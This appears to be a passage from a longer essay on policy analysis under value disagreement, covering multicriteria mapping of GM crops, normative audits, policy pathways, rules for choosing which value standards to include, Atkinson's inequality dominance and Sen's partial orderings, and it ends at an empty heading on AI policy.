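People in a real dispute often disagree about the options, criteria and scores, which everyone in the invented example accepts. Researchers at the University of Sussex developed multicriteria mapping for such disputes in the late 1990s. They first applied it to genetically modified (GM) oilseed rape in Britain, during intense public conflict over GM food. In *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, Stirling and Mayer (2001) criticised regulators' existing procedures for neglecting many possible effects of a new technology. Mayer worked for GeneWatch, a group concerned about genetic modification, and the food company Unilever paid for the study.

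According to the University of Sussex's *Case studies*, the researchers interviewed twelve people from companies that produce GM crops, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, universities and environmental organizations. Each participant compared the same six farming strategies: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional intensive farming, and GM crops under three different policy frameworks. Participants could also add their own strategies, and they added 18 in total. They chose their own criteria too, 117 in all. Every participant, including those from government and industry, cared about something that the official approval process for GM crops did not cover.

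Participants scored each strategy twice on each criterion, once under pessimistic assumptions and once under optimistic ones, and then weighted the criteria. Each person's final ranking was therefore a set of ranges, some of which overlapped. The rankings differed enormously but shared some patterns. People with quite different outlooks rated organic farming above the GM strategies on environmental grounds, and organic farming also tended to do best overall, though with more disagreement. Only the government advisers preferred voluntary controls on GM crops, the government's policy at the time, to legally binding ones. Participants' detailed scores and views were also somewhat less polarized. One industry participant scored organic farming as highly as any GM strategy, and one opponent of GM crops conceded that some GM strategies at their best might match some alternatives at their worst.

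Organic farming's good showing is weak evidence that it was the best policy. The researchers picked the twelve to cover the range of opinion, so the number who favored an option doesn't show how widely it was supported. The finding about voluntary controls is more useful because it showed the government that its policy had little support outside its circle of advisers, at least among the people interviewed.

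Robert and Zeckhauser list the weighting of criteria as one source of value disagreement in policy analysis. In this study, differences in weights explained only part of the disagreement. The participants differed mainly over which issues to include, how to frame them and how to measure a strategy's performance. The study covered only twelve people and one crop, so it can't settle the general question, but an analyst who had fixed the criteria in advance and varied only the weights would have missed most of this dispute.

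When people supply their own scores, the analysis no longer has a fixed factual model, so a difference between two rankings may reflect different beliefs about farming as well as different values. Coburn, Stirling and Bone (2025), in *Multicriteria Mapping Manual*, try to separate beliefs from values by asking interviewees to justify their scores with evidence or argument and to express their personal priorities in the weights. They concede that scores also contain personal judgment, since interviewees have to convert raw figures, such as costs, into scores that reflect how much the differences matter to them.

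The manual sets out five steps: select options, define criteria, assess scores, assign weights and review the ranks. Interviewees can return to any earlier step if the final ranking looks wrong to them. An interview usually takes about two hours and never more than three. Coburn and her colleagues suggest starting with seven to nine options and say that about twelve criteria is the practical limit. Even seven options require 168 scores if each gets two scores on each of twelve criteria, and the manual allows 60 to 90 minutes for scoring. Coburn and her colleagues consider the reasons people give at least as important as the numbers, and they warn against using the method to produce a single combined ranking.

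Later projects have been larger. One on obesity policy involved more than 180 respondents, with researchers in nine countries. The GM study was open to the objection that it included only specialists. A project on the shortage of kidneys for transplant addressed this by consulting four panels of twelve ordinary residents of the London borough of Camden. The University of Sussex's *Publications and resources* lists applications as recent as a 2022 study of groundwater in sub-Saharan Africa.

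### The normative audit

An interviewer in multicriteria mapping may press people to explain their reasons but may not tell them those reasons are bad. Robeyns (2020), in *'Normative audit' as a method for political philosophy*, proposes a method that includes such criticism. A philosopher takes an institution or a policy problem, collects every argument people have made about it, and adds any important ones they have missed. The philosopher also works out what words like "freedom" mean in each argument, since a policy may increase freedom in one sense and reduce it in another.

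The audit then discards arguments that contain logical errors or rely on false factual claims. Next, it looks for inconsistencies within the institution, such as a tax deduction that only makes sense on a principle the rest of the tax code ignores. Finally, it sets out the remaining options and, without recommending one, explains which a person should favor if they care more about one value than another.

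Robeyns and Sem de Maagt had applied this approach to Dutch inheritance tax, which charges different rates to children, other relatives and people outside the family. They concluded that nothing could justify the different rates and that the government should abolish them. They did not propose a full replacement, because the right design depends partly on how people weigh freedom against limiting inequality.

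The economist John Quiggin compared the idea to the distinction many mainstream economists draw between positive and normative economics. On that view, a sound analysis lays out the choices and trade-offs without drawing on the economist's own preferences. Quiggin said the distinction had drawn a lot of criticism and asked whether the same criticism applied to the audit. Robeyns answered that those economists think they should never prescribe, whereas she thinks philosophers should prescribe in some circumstances but not in others. She also accepted that some personal values always enter the analysis, if only through the choice of topic.

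This is a good answer to the charge of thinking that all philosophy should be neutral, but it doesn't fully address Quiggin's worry about whether an audit can be neutral even when its author wants it to be. The Dutch case suggests that an audit can't be entirely neutral. Someone who believes that parents have a special claim to provide for their children might deny that equal rates are the only defensible ones, and would want to argue with the auditors rather than just read their map. The audit seems most secure where the auditors point out a plain contradiction or a false statistic, and less so where they conclude that no justification exists.

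### Mapmakers and navigators

The procedure so far assumes that people know their standards before they see the results. Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, argue that they often don't, because learning what a goal requires can change how much people want it. In their hypothetical case, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C at the lowest cost. It taxes carbon and subsidizes renewable energy, and energy companies respond by growing large amounts of crops for fuel. Clearing land for the crops releases greenhouse gases, and food prices rise. People who had not considered food security relevant to climate policy now have to add it to their criteria, and some may decide that the 2°C goal needs revising.

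Edenhofer and Kowarsch therefore want scientific advisers to map several "policy pathways", each consisting of goals, the means of reaching them and the likely consequences, including side effects. Advisers and affected groups define the problem together and then explore the pathways. The public debates the results, and politicians choose. In their terms, the advisers are mapmakers and the politicians are navigators. After the government has acted, researchers check what happened and revise the map.

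One of their reasons for presenting several pathways is that nobody can identify the best one before exploring the others. Uncertainty about large environmental problems also makes it practically impossible to show that any one pathway is best. They also hope to stop politicians from claiming that science left them no choice. Whether this works depends on which pathways are included. They want politicians and other affected groups to help choose them, since advisers can explore only a few.

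Working Group III of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses ways to limit climate change, already worked partly in this way. Its 2014 report explored what more and less ambitious targets for limiting warming would involve, but did not recommend one. Edenhofer and Kowarsch were fairly critical of this work, even though Edenhofer had helped to lead the group. They wanted later reports to connect the pathways more directly to the values that people dispute, and to compare systematically what the world would look like with 1.5, 2 or 3.5°C of warming.

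### How quickly the runs multiply

Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that such a map would take an immense amount of work, partly because the number of combinations grows quickly. Suppose an analysis of a flood defense raises five questions of value: which discount rate to use, whether people abroad count, how much extra weight the poor should get, how to value a life, and whether damage to nature matters in itself. With three possible answers to each question, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and each needs its own run. A sixth question with three answers would raise the number to 729.

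For a simple scoring table, a computer finishes 243 runs almost instantly. Much more computation is needed when a model has to search for the best policy again under each standard, as researchers sometimes do with climate models such as JUSTICE. Even when the runs are quick, someone has to read the results, and few ministers will read 243 recommendations.

The usual shortcut is to start from one set of answers and change one at a time. This takes only 11 runs, one for the starting point and two for each question, but it can miss effects that appear only when two answers change together. Suppose the flood defense costs $150 million now and in 30 years will bring $150 million in benefits to residents and another $150 million to people across the border. The analyst starts with a discount rate of 3 percent and counts only residents.

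| Who counts | Value today at 3% | Value today at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Residents only | $62 million | $83 million |
| Residents and people abroad | $124 million | $166 million |

Neither lowering the discount rate nor counting people abroad is enough on its own to justify the project, but doing both is. An analyst who changed one answer at a time would miss this. Solving for the borders, as in the map of weights, avoids the problem because it covers every combination at once. The results get harder to present with more criteria, though. With four criteria the map is a solid pyramid instead of a triangle, and with twelve it can't be drawn.

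### Standards that don't fit into weights

Some standards concern rights or procedures, and an analyst who turns them into weights changes what they mean. Take the standard "reject anything the government adopts in secret". Suppose the analyst gives openness a weight of 0.2 and present income a weight of 0.8. Secret release scores 9 on income and 0 on openness, for a total of 7.2. A slower public release that scored 6 on income and 10 on openness would get 6.8, so secret release would win. Raising the weight on openness would reverse that result, but a large enough gain in income could still justify secrecy, and people who hold the standard would reject secrecy however large the gain.

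Multicriteria mapping lets people declare a "principle" alongside their criteria. An option that violates a person's principle drops out of that person's ranking, however well it scores on the criteria. Coburn and colleagues acknowledge that many economists consider such absolute judgments irrational. They answer by comparing these judgments to dictionary order, in which a word that begins with A comes before one that begins with B, whatever letters follow.

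A principle removes a policy from the whole map of weights instead of moving a border. If someone requires a safety score of at least 5, both immediate releases drop out, and staged release wins the corner where open release used to win. Its share of the map rises to about 85 percent. A drawback of thresholds is that they exclude a policy that scores 4.9 on safety, whatever else it offers, but allow one that scores 5.

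Other procedural standards give the analyst nothing to score. For example, someone may hold that the right policy is whichever one the legislature adopts after a free debate. That standard doesn't favor any of the four policies until the debate has happened. The analyst can say so in the report but can't add a row for that standard to the table.

### Leaving the choice to those who answer for it

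A busy minister may find a table of conditional recommendations useless. Stirling recalled in *Keep it complex* (2010) that several civil servants told him the results of the GM study, set out in this way, would be "absolutely no use" in practical policymaking. A minister who can't decide between the rows may also delay the decision. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff, commenting on Robeyns's proposal, observed that making no decision is a decision to stay where we are. In the invented example, a government that delayed would be keeping the technology unreleased, which is in effect a moratorium. Or the minister may ask the analyst which row to follow, and then the choice depends on the analyst's own values after all. Linquiti warns that a recommendation reached like that hides the trade-off behind it.

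Readers may also pick the row they like. An official who already wanted open release can quote the 8.4 without mentioning the standard that produced it.

Stirling replies that advice with a single answer is easier to abuse. He had reviewed 63 studies that put a price on the health and environmental damage from different energy technologies. Individual studies often presented their findings as nearly certain, yet their estimates differed by many orders of magnitude and together could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A politician could therefore pick a convenient study and call the decision scientific. When one document contains the full range of results, opponents can at least see which ones the politician ignored. Stirling accepts that conditional advice can still be manipulated, and claims only that it makes political pressure easier to see.

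He also denies that such advice prevents decisions. The Bank of England's interest-rate committee publishes its members' conflicting recommendations and their reasons, and it still sets a rate. When he finally presented the GM results to Mo Mowlam, the responsible cabinet minister, she welcomed having the alternatives laid out, and he concluded that the obstacle had been some of the people around her. This is one anecdote from an advocate of the method, and it doesn't show that the results changed what she did, but it suggests that officials are not always good judges of what their ministers can use.

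The main argument for conditional advice is that the minister should decide how much present income is worth against the safety of later generations, because voters can remove a minister but not an economist or a climate scientist. Edenhofer and Kowarsch likewise think that politicians, not researchers, should negotiate a political consensus. A minister who has seen the map and announces open release can no longer say that the experts required it. If the scores are right, the minister has to defend giving income more than 5/8 of the weight, and anyone who thinks that is too much can vote against the minister at the next election.

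That works only if the public sees the map. If ministers keep it to themselves, nobody outside the government can hold them to the weights behind their choice.

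## Deciding which standards to include

Repeating an analysis under several standards doesn't remove the value choice, because someone still has to decide which standards to include. Publishing the map lets voters see which weights a minister chose, but only among the standards the analyst put on it. The triangle in the invented example covers every way of weighting three criteria, but it can't represent the views of someone who cares most about animals.

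Including every standard that anyone holds is unattractive. The political scientist Harold Lasswell, a founder of policy analysis, told analysts in 1951 to clarify the values at stake in a policy and warned that they would find conflicts. The passage, which Linquiti quotes, includes a demand for a world community that respects human dignity and a demand to make the world safe for white supremacy. Lasswell built his version of policy analysis on human dignity and appealed to the "dominant American tradition" in its favor, while conceding that the country's treatment of Black people contradicted it. Tradition is a weak ground for excluding white supremacy, because an analyst who wants to exclude it needs a rule that would still do so in a country whose tradition favored it.

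### Four rules for admission

Thoma (2023), in *Social Science, Policy and Democracy*, distinguishes three sets of values that could make research relevant to policy: the policy-maker's own, those a legitimate democratic process would choose, and all those that members of the population reasonably hold. Some philosophers appeal instead to the values that are objectively correct, as Schroeder (2016) notes in *Using Democratic Values in Science*. Each idea suggests a rule for which standards to include.

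| Admit a standard if | Who applies the rule | Who has no say |
|---|---|---|
| Enough of the public holds it | Whoever designs the survey | Foreigners, future people, animals, and groups too small to reach the threshold |
| Philosophers can defend it | Philosophers, or an analyst who reads them | Almost everyone else |
| The law or the client requires it | Legislators or the client | The client's opponents, and anyone the law ignores |
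| Democratic procedures endorse it | Voters, legislatures or citizens' panels | The losing side, foreigners, future people and animals |

A standard can give weight to people who cannot be consulted. Nobody can survey people who will be born in 2150, but the future standard counts their safety, and some present citizens hold that standard. Under three of the four rules, however, later generations depend on enough voters, legislators or clients caring about them. Under the fourth, philosophers can argue for the interests of future people, foreigners or animals even when hardly anyone else does.

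White supremacy is a hard case for two of the rules. Most Virginians supported their state's ban on interracial marriage until the US Supreme Court struck it down in 1967. An analyst there in 1951 would have found support for white supremacy in both opinion polls and state law. Thoma's version of the public rule includes the word "reasonably" as a safeguard, but the analyst then has to decide what is reasonable.

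The philosophers' rule easily excludes white supremacy, since the arguments for it are bad. The rule is harder to apply when able people disagree about a standard. Thoma points out that philosophers still don't agree on what well-being is, even though exchanging arguments is their job. So the analyst has to decide how much support makes a standard defensible, and whose support counts. Climate economists face the same questions when they survey experts to set a range of discount rates.

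### Ethical and political grounds

Philosophers of science have a related debate about the value judgments scientists make in research. In *Thinking about Values in Science*, Schroeder divides the arguments into ethical ones, about which values are right, and political ones, about which values can legitimately guide a public decision when citizens disagree.

The two can conflict, as they did over hormesis, in which a substance that is harmful in large doses does some good in very small ones. The evidence is uncertain, so researchers must decide which way to lean. Kristin Shrader-Frechette argued that policy-makers may lean toward assuming a benefit only if the people who bear the risk would give informed consent. Schroeder accepts this as an ethical principle for a doctor, but thinks it can't bind a government, because every government that permits some industrial pollution or lets trucks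 carry hazardous waste puts people at risk without asking each of them. Ortwin Renn, writing in the same collection, started from the public's many conflicting values and looked for a fair way to decide among them.

Schroeder thinks political norms should guide most, but not all, value judgments in science. A toxicologist at a government agency should probably follow them, while a scientist who pays for a private project can follow personal ethics. Policy analysts can make the same distinction. The civil servant who advises on releasing the new technology helps exercise public power, which is a good reason to include standards that citizens hold even if the civil servant dislikes them. An independent philosopher who writes about the same choice has more freedom to include only standards that survive criticism.

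### When the public is wrong

A political approach needs some limit, or it will let in any standard the majority wants. In *The Limits of Democratizing Science*, Schroeder imagines members of the public advising on a drug trial who propose believing white patients' reports of pain but questioning Black patients' reports. Scientists clearly ought to refuse, but it is hard to explain why in a way that doesn't also let them refuse whenever they disagree with the public.

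Schroeder considers letting scientists refuse when they disagree very strongly, but rejects the idea because it protects the scientists, not the victims of racism who need protection. Letting scientists overrule any serious moral error seems better, but they disagree about what counts as a serious moral error, so their personal values would again shape the results. Common guidelines written by a professional association would only replace each scientist's values with the profession's.

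Schroeder proposes excluding values that conflict with the foundations of democratic authority. The public's judgments deserve deference because citizens are equals, so a judgment that denies this equality undermines the reason to defer to it. This rule excludes white supremacy regardless of local tradition, which makes it more reliable than Lasswell's appeal to American tradition.

It excludes little else. Schroeder accepts that giving low weight to animal welfare may be a grave moral error, but scientists committed to democracy would have to accept that weighting because it doesn't threaten equality among citizens. By the same reasoning, a standard that ignores foreigners or people not yet born would probably pass. Schroeder also notes that merely having a stake in a decision doesn't give someone a right to make it. Pesticide manufacturers abroad care about American environmental policy,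 but nobody thinks they should vote on it. That seems right about votes, but it doesn't justify leaving foreigners' health out of the analysis.

Even within the rule's limits, someone has to interpret it. Some political philosophers think that treating citizens as equals requires a government to give them all robust access to education and health care, while others would overturn only the most blatantly racist or sexist policies. Mapping Ignorance's *Too much democracy in democratic science?* (2023) objects that scientists may be worse than the public at judging which values fit the foundations of democracy, and suggests that Schroeder's argument better supports supervision by political or legal experts. An analyst who applies the rule on their own is open to this objection. Courts and legislatures have a better claim to interpret the rule, although they also wrote and long tolerated Virginia's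 ban.

### Who loses when procedures choose

Democratic procedures usually end with one winner, so an analyst who includes only the standards those procedures endorse may end up with a single standard. Le Bihan, in *How to Not Secure Public Trust in Science*, gives the example of the wolves around Yellowstone National Park. Many hunters and ranchers regard wildlife as a resource for people to use, while many wolf-watchers want the animals protected for their own sake. In April 2021 Montana's elected legislature ordered a reduction in the number of wolves. A commission appointed by the elected governor took public comments, then allowed neck snares and raised the quotas near the park. State ecologists' models treated wolves as interchangeable, so losing a pack leader counted the same as losing a sickly straggler. Le Bihan concludes that people who value wolves as individuals had no good reason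 to trust advice based on the winners' values, even if those values were chosen democratically.

Groups with a history of exclusion can lose for much longer. The US government created the National Bison Range in Montana in 1908 on reservation land that it had taken illegally, and it excluded the Confederated Salish and Kootenai Tribes from managing the herd. The tribes see people and nature as intertwined, but federal conservationists put the bison behind a fence. Elections and public consultation continued throughout, but the tribes needed about a century of legal battles to get the range back.

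Thoma answers by separating two purposes of research, which are to guide the government's decision and to inform the citizens who debate it and judge the government afterwards. Thoma imagines a child who wants a holiday by the water and is outvoted by brothers who want ice cream. Their parents give them a dossier that covers only the ice cream at each possible destination. Even if the children had voted fairly on what the dossier should contain, the child who likes water couldn't tell which places have a beach, so couldn't propose a compromise or find an ally. Thoma calls this epistemic inequality, meaning that some citizens have the facts they need to argue for what they value and others don't.

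This is a good reason to include more standards in an analysis than the government will act on. Montana could follow the legislature's standard and still publish how each quota would affect wolf packs. Thoma recommends indexes that users can reweight and dashboards such as New Zealand's, which reports 12 aspects of well-being without adding them up. But a dashboard has limited room, and Thoma acknowledges that choosing what to put on it is still a value judgment.

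### A cap that settles the question

The OECD's Better Life Index lets users put all the weight on one of its 11 aspects of well-being. An analyst might find that too permissive. Suppose the analyst in the invented example considers the corners of the weight map extreme and includes only standards that give no criterion more than 60 percent of the weight.

Open release won on the map only where income got more than 5/8 of the weight, so it can no longer win. A moratorium won only where 4F > 7I + 6P, where F, I and P are the weights on the future, income and the poorest. F can be at most 0.6, so the left side is at most 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. I and P must then add up to at least 0.4, so the right side is at least 6 × 0.4 = 2.4. The moratorium can therefore only tie with staged release, and only with 0.6 on the future, 0.4 on the poorest and nothing on income, where both score 6.8. Staged release wins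 everywhere else.

The analyst could truthfully report that no policy beats staged release under any standard considered. Readers would probably take that as a finding about the policies, but it follows from the cap. The cap removes 48 percent of the map, including all three standards that people in the country hold, because each gives one criterion a weight of 0.7 or 0.8. If the cap were 70 percent, open release would be the best policy in about 7 percent of the remaining area and the moratorium in about 8 percent.

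A rule that every criterion must get at least 20 percent of the weight is stricter than the cap, though it sounds gentler. It also limits any one criterion to 60 percent, and it rules out the tie. Rescaling the scores can also undo the cap's effect. If every safety score were halved, open release would win again, by 6.2 to 5.4, with weights of 0.6 on income and 0.4 on the future.

An analyst may have a good reason to cap the weight a standard can put on one goal. Perhaps a standard that puts 80 percent of the weight on income neglects the poor and the future. But that is an argument against the income standard, and people who hold that standard should get a chance to answer it.

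Disclosing the cap helps because a reader with a spreadsheet can try a different one, but disclosure helps less when a study is complicated. In *Democratic Values*, Schroeder examines a 1996 study of disease around the world, in which researchers reported that psychiatric conditions caused almost 11 percent of the total burden. The figure was 10.5 percent when they discounted future health losses and gave extra weight to losses in the middle years of life, and 5.6 percent when they did neither. They published both results but put only the higher one in their headline findings. Schroeder counted more than ten value choices that affected the study's results, and thinks a non-expert would find it virtually impossible to work out how they interact.

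Counting shares of the map is a value judgment of the same kind. Staged release wins 71 percent of the uncapped map only because the calculation counts every point equally, including weights that nobody holds. Counting each of the three standards once would give open release, staged release and a moratorium a third each. If 60 percent of citizens held the income standard, counting people would put open release first. Official statisticians make this sort of choice too. Thoma explains that Britain's headline inflation index weights households by spending, which gives rich households more influence, and that in 2022 the statistics office announced additional indexes that count every household equally.

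### Does choosing a range need another standard?

A skeptic can use these difficulties to argue against exploring ranges at all. The analyst explores several standards because people disagree about which is right, but people also disagree about how to decide which standards to include. Consistency seems to require exploring several rules for deciding, but the analyst then needs a rule for choosing those rules, and so on without end. If the analyst must eventually assume a rule, the skeptic asks why assuming one standard at the start wasn't acceptable.

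Choosing which standards to include requires a value judgment, and defending that judgment requires another, but the same regress arises when an analyst uses only one standard. An analyst who argues for the income standard relies on some view of what makes a moral argument good, and one who uses it because the law requires it relies on a reason to obey the law. People dispute such views and reasons too. Every analysis therefore rests on some value judgment that it doesn't defend, so the regress is no reason to prefer a single standard to a range.

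Sometimes an analyst can also stop early without being arbitrary. If a poll, a panel of philosophers and the legislature would each admit different standards, but staged release was the best option under all of them, nobody would need to decide which body should choose. In the invented example, how the standards are chosen does affect the result. A law that requires the income standard leads to open release, the 60 percent cap leads to staged release, and admitting whatever standards citizens hold leads to three different answers.

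Including a standard in an analysis commits the analyst to less than endorsing it would. Two people who disagree about whether safety deserves a weight of 0.1 or 0.8 can agree that both views belong in the analysis. Schroeder cites a similar distinction in ordinary politics from Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, who observe that liberals may respect someone who favors capital punishment, but not someone who favors racial discrimination, even if they think the two policies equally wrong. Schroeder likewise expects scientists to work sometimes from public values that they reject but consider reasonable. In the dioxin research, a scientist who cares most about health might have to classify a borderline tumor as benign because the public cares more about avoiding overregulation. Schroeder regards this as a real burden on the scientist, who is also a citizen. Reporting the results under both sets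 of values would lighten that burden.

The reply works well for standards inside the range but badly for those outside it. Calling a standard inadmissible is a stronger claim than calling it mistaken, because it means that even people who may be wrong themselves needn't consider it. An analyst who argues that income should get 40 percent of the weight disagrees with someone who says 80, but one who imposes the 60 percent cap treats that person's view as inadmissible. That stronger claim is easy to defend for white supremacy but not for the income standard, which a large part of economics takes seriously.

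How cautious an analyst should be about including a doubtful standard depends on how the results will be used. If the report lists each standard's recommendation separately, an unnecessary standard adds a row to read, though a row for white supremacy would also lend it some respectability. Caution matters more if the analyst plans to keep only the conclusions that every included standard supports, because a single standard can then eliminate a conclusion that all the others support. A white supremacist standard could eliminate any conclusion in favor of treating citizens equally.

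## Conclusions that hold under every standard in the range

Some policies are worse than an available alternative under every standard in the range, so an analyst can reject them without deciding which standard is right. One option dominates another if it is at least as good under every standard in the range and better under at least one. In the invented example, open release beats secret release by 8.4 to 7.4 under the income standard, by 4.2 to 2.6 under the poverty standard and by 2.1 to 1.8 under the future standard. The government therefore has no reason to release the technology secretly as long as it can release it openly.

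The other five of the six pairs of policies stay unranked. Staged release beats open release under two standards but loses to it under the income standard. A moratorium comes first under the future standard and last under the other two. Even secret release and staged release are unranked, because secret release scores 0.4 points higher under the income standard. The result is a partial ordering, a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. It eliminates one policy and leaves the government to choose among the other three.

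Secret release does not rank ahead of open release at any point on the map of weights, so the case against it does not depend on which weights are chosen. Rescaling the scores can't change that, because it preserves the order of the two policies' scores on each criterion.

The case for open release is less secure against new facts. If open release let foreign firms copy the technology and the policy's income score fell from 10 to 8, it would get only 6.8 under the income standard, and neither policy would dominate the other. A new criterion could have the same effect. Someone who thinks secrecy keeps the technology away from hostile armies would want to add military security to the table, and secret release might do better on it.

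### Ranking incomes without agreeing how much equality matters

Even when a range contains infinitely many standards, they can all agree on how to rank some options. For example, people who dislike inequality may think it matters slightly, more than anything else, or anywhere in between. The economist Anthony Atkinson worked out when all of those views agree on a ranking in *On the measurement of inequality* (1970).

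A social welfare function is inequality-averse if its score never falls when money moves from a richer person to a poorer one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them. The following test also assumes that only the incomes matter, not who receives them. Two distributions with the same total can be compared by ordering people from poorest to richest and adding their incomes one at a time. If one distribution's running total is never lower than the other's, and is higher somewhere, it is better under every inequality-averse function, except that functions indifferent to some transfers may rank the two equally. Economists usually plot the running totals as shares of all income, which gives a Lorenz curve, and check whether one curve stays above the other without crossing it.

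Take three ways of dividing an income of 100 among three people.

| Incomes | Running total: poorest person | Poorest two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 30, 50) | 20 | 50 | 100 |
| (10, 30, 60) | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| (15, 20, 65) | 15 | 35 | 100 |

The distribution (20, 30, 50) ranks above (10, 30, 60) because its running total is higher for the poorest person and for the poorest two. Moving 10 from the richest person to the poorest turns (10, 30, 60) into (20, 30, 50), and no inequality-averse function ranks the result lower. The general proof also relies on transfers, because whenever one distribution passes the test against another, some series of transfers from richer to poorer people turns the lower-ranked distribution into the higher-ranked one.

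The running totals of (15, 20, 65) and (10, 30, 60) cross, because the poorest person has more in the first but the poorest two together have more in the second. Under a standard that counts only the poorest person's income, the first is better, by 15 to 10. Another standard might count each person's income only up to 30, perhaps because 30 is enough to live on. The second distribution is then better, with a score of 10 + 30 + 30 = 70 against 15 + 20 + 30 = 65. Both standards are inequality-averse, so an analyst who knows only that inequality is bad can't rank the pair. The ranking also depends on the cap. With a cap of 20 the first is better, by 55 to 50, and with a cap of 25 the two tie. Two people who care only about income below the poverty line could therefore disagree because they draw the line in different places.

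Atkinson found the result by treating inequality as mathematically the same problem as risk. Someone who dislikes risk compares spreads of possible outcomes much as someone who dislikes inequality compares spreads of income. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm had published similar ideas in 1969. According to Aaberge (2017), a tribute to Atkinson, he learned of them only after a journal had accepted his article.

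The theorem, which Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) credit to both men, covers only different ways of dividing a fixed amount, and most policies also change the amount. In 1983 Anthony Shorrocks extended the test to distributions with different totals by comparing cumulative amounts of money instead of cumulative shares. The extended test still often cannot rank a richer, less equal society against a poorer, more equal one. For example, it cannot rank (10, 30, 70) against (20, 30, 50), because the first has a higher total but leaves the poorest person with less.

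When the curves cross, an analyst can rank more pairs of distributions by narrowing the range of standards. Atkinson (2008) explored one way to do this in *More on the measurement of inequality*, written in 1973. It amounts to keeping only standards under which a transfer between two poor people matters at least as much as an equal transfer between two richer people with the same gap between them. Every such standard ranks (14, 25, 61) at least as high as (10, 30, 60), although their running totals cross. The standard with the cap at 30 drops out of the range because under it, moving 5 from someone with 40 to someone with 25 does good, but moving 5 from someone with 25 to someone with 10 does none. The remaining standards still disagree on how to rank (15, 20, 65) against (10, 30, 60).

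Atkinson's range also leaves out views about how people got their money. Someone who thinks the richest of the three earned all of the 60 might oppose taking 10 of it, whatever the Lorenz curves look like.

### Comparing options without agreeing on perfection

Claims based on work are harder to leave out of a general theory of justice. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen imagines three children quarreling over a flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, Bob is so poor that he has no other toys, and Carla made it. An economic egalitarian would probably give the flute to Bob, and a libertarian would give it to Carla. A utilitarian, who wants the most happiness overall, might lean toward Anne. Sen thinks each child's claim has serious arguments behind it and that impartial people may never agree on who should get the flute.

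Many philosophers would take this as a reason to keep working until they found the correct principles. John Rawls, the most influential of them, tried to identify the principles people would choose for a perfectly just society if they didn't know their own place in it. Sen replies that a description of perfect justice is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing two policies. It isn't necessary because the two can be compared directly, just as we can find out whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley without measuring Everest. It isn't sufficient because the option closest to the ideal may not be the best one available. Someone who prefers red wine to white may like a mixture of the two least of all, although the mixture is closer to red wine than white wine is.

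*The Idea of Justice* instead keeps the rankings shared by every standard that survives critical scrutiny. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft both argued for abolishing slavery. Sen supposes that Smith would have wanted a larger role for markets afterwards, but they could agree on abolition without settling that question. Shared rankings help less with small differences, such as whether a top income tax rate of 40 percent is more just than one of 39 percent. Sometimes the facts remove a conflict between standards. If Carla, who made the flute, also turned out to be the poorest child, two of the three arguments would favor giving it to her.

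Sen counts only the standards that withstand impartial public reasoning, so a conclusion can hold without everyone's consent. A slave-owner might never agree to abolition, but Sen claims that the slave-owner's arguments would fail under such reasoning. The partial ordering therefore depends on which standards withstand scrutiny, and people dispute that too.

Other philosophers have accepted less of the argument. Valentini thinks that most of Sen's criticisms either misrepresent Rawls or are correct but matter little. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) rejects the claim that theories of perfect justice are redundant, but agrees that philosophers should spend more time on improving the world as it is. Policy analysts need only the weaker point, because they are comparing a list of available options and can do so while philosophers argue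 about the ideal. Sen's argument means they don't have to agree on a perfect society, but they still need standards for what makes one option better than another.

### Choosing among options that nothing beats

A partial ordering often leaves more than one option to choose from. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. In the invented example, open release, staged release and a moratorium are all maximal, and none is optimal. Sen thinks that choosing a maximal option is perfectly reasonable and that people who insist on an optimal one expect too much of reasoning.

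He illustrates this with Buridan's ass, which couldn't decide which of two haystacks was better and starved, though either would have saved it. Sen makes the same point about American health care. In a 2007 lecture, published in 2008 and also called *The Idea of Justice*, he compared the United States, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance, with the same country after fixing only that problem. The book argues that if several schemes for universal coverage would each be more just than the status quo, a government should adopt one of them even if nobody can rank them.

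The advice works less well for the government with the new technology. Starving between the haystacks is worse than choosing either one, but delaying the technology amounts to a moratorium, which is one of the maximal options and the best one under the future standard. If officials acted only when a change dominated the status quo, they would never release the technology, and people who hold the income and poverty standards could fairly complain that the rule let the future standard alone block the release.

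The reason two options are unranked also matters. Sen distinguishes tentative incompleteness, which more information or thought might remove, from assertive incompleteness, which remains when the reasoning is finished. His example of the second is a man who can stop terrorists from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh or from killing a thousand people somewhere else, but not both. After thinking as hard as he can, he may still be unable to rank the two. Research can remove only tentative incompleteness, and a decision may be needed before the research is finished.

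### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

People can agree to reject secret release for different reasons. Someone who holds the income standard can object that it earns less than open release, while someone who holds the poverty standard can object that the poorest gain less from it. John Stuart Mill observed that people with different ultimate standards often agree on more immediate goals. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes the passage at the start of the lectures *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*.

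In his later work, Rawls developed a similar idea, which he called an overlapping consensus. People with different religions and moral philosophies accept the same principles of justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He contrasted this with a truce, such as one between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century, which either side might break once it was strong enough. In an overlapping consensus, people would keep supporting the principles even if their own group gained power, because they think the principles are right.

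Sunstein (1995), in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, describes a less demanding kind of agreement, in which people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow explanation for it, without agreeing on any fundamental principle. When they disagree about something abstract, they move to something more particular. For instance, two judges with different theories of why free speech matters might still agree that the government may not jail a newspaper editor for criticizing it. Sunstein regards this as a source of social stability and a way for people who disagree deeply to show each other respect.

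Conversely, Sunstein (2007) points out in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* that people who write constitutions often agree on an abstract phrase, such as "freedom of speech", while disagreeing about what it requires.

These agreements resemble dominance but are weaker evidence about a policy. Anyone with the scores and the weights can check dominance by calculation. But people may agree to a policy because they are tired, have struck a bargain or have misjudged what their own standard implies. If people who hold the income standard sign up to a staged release, that doesn't make it the best policy under that standard, though signing may still be sensible.

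### An application to AI policy

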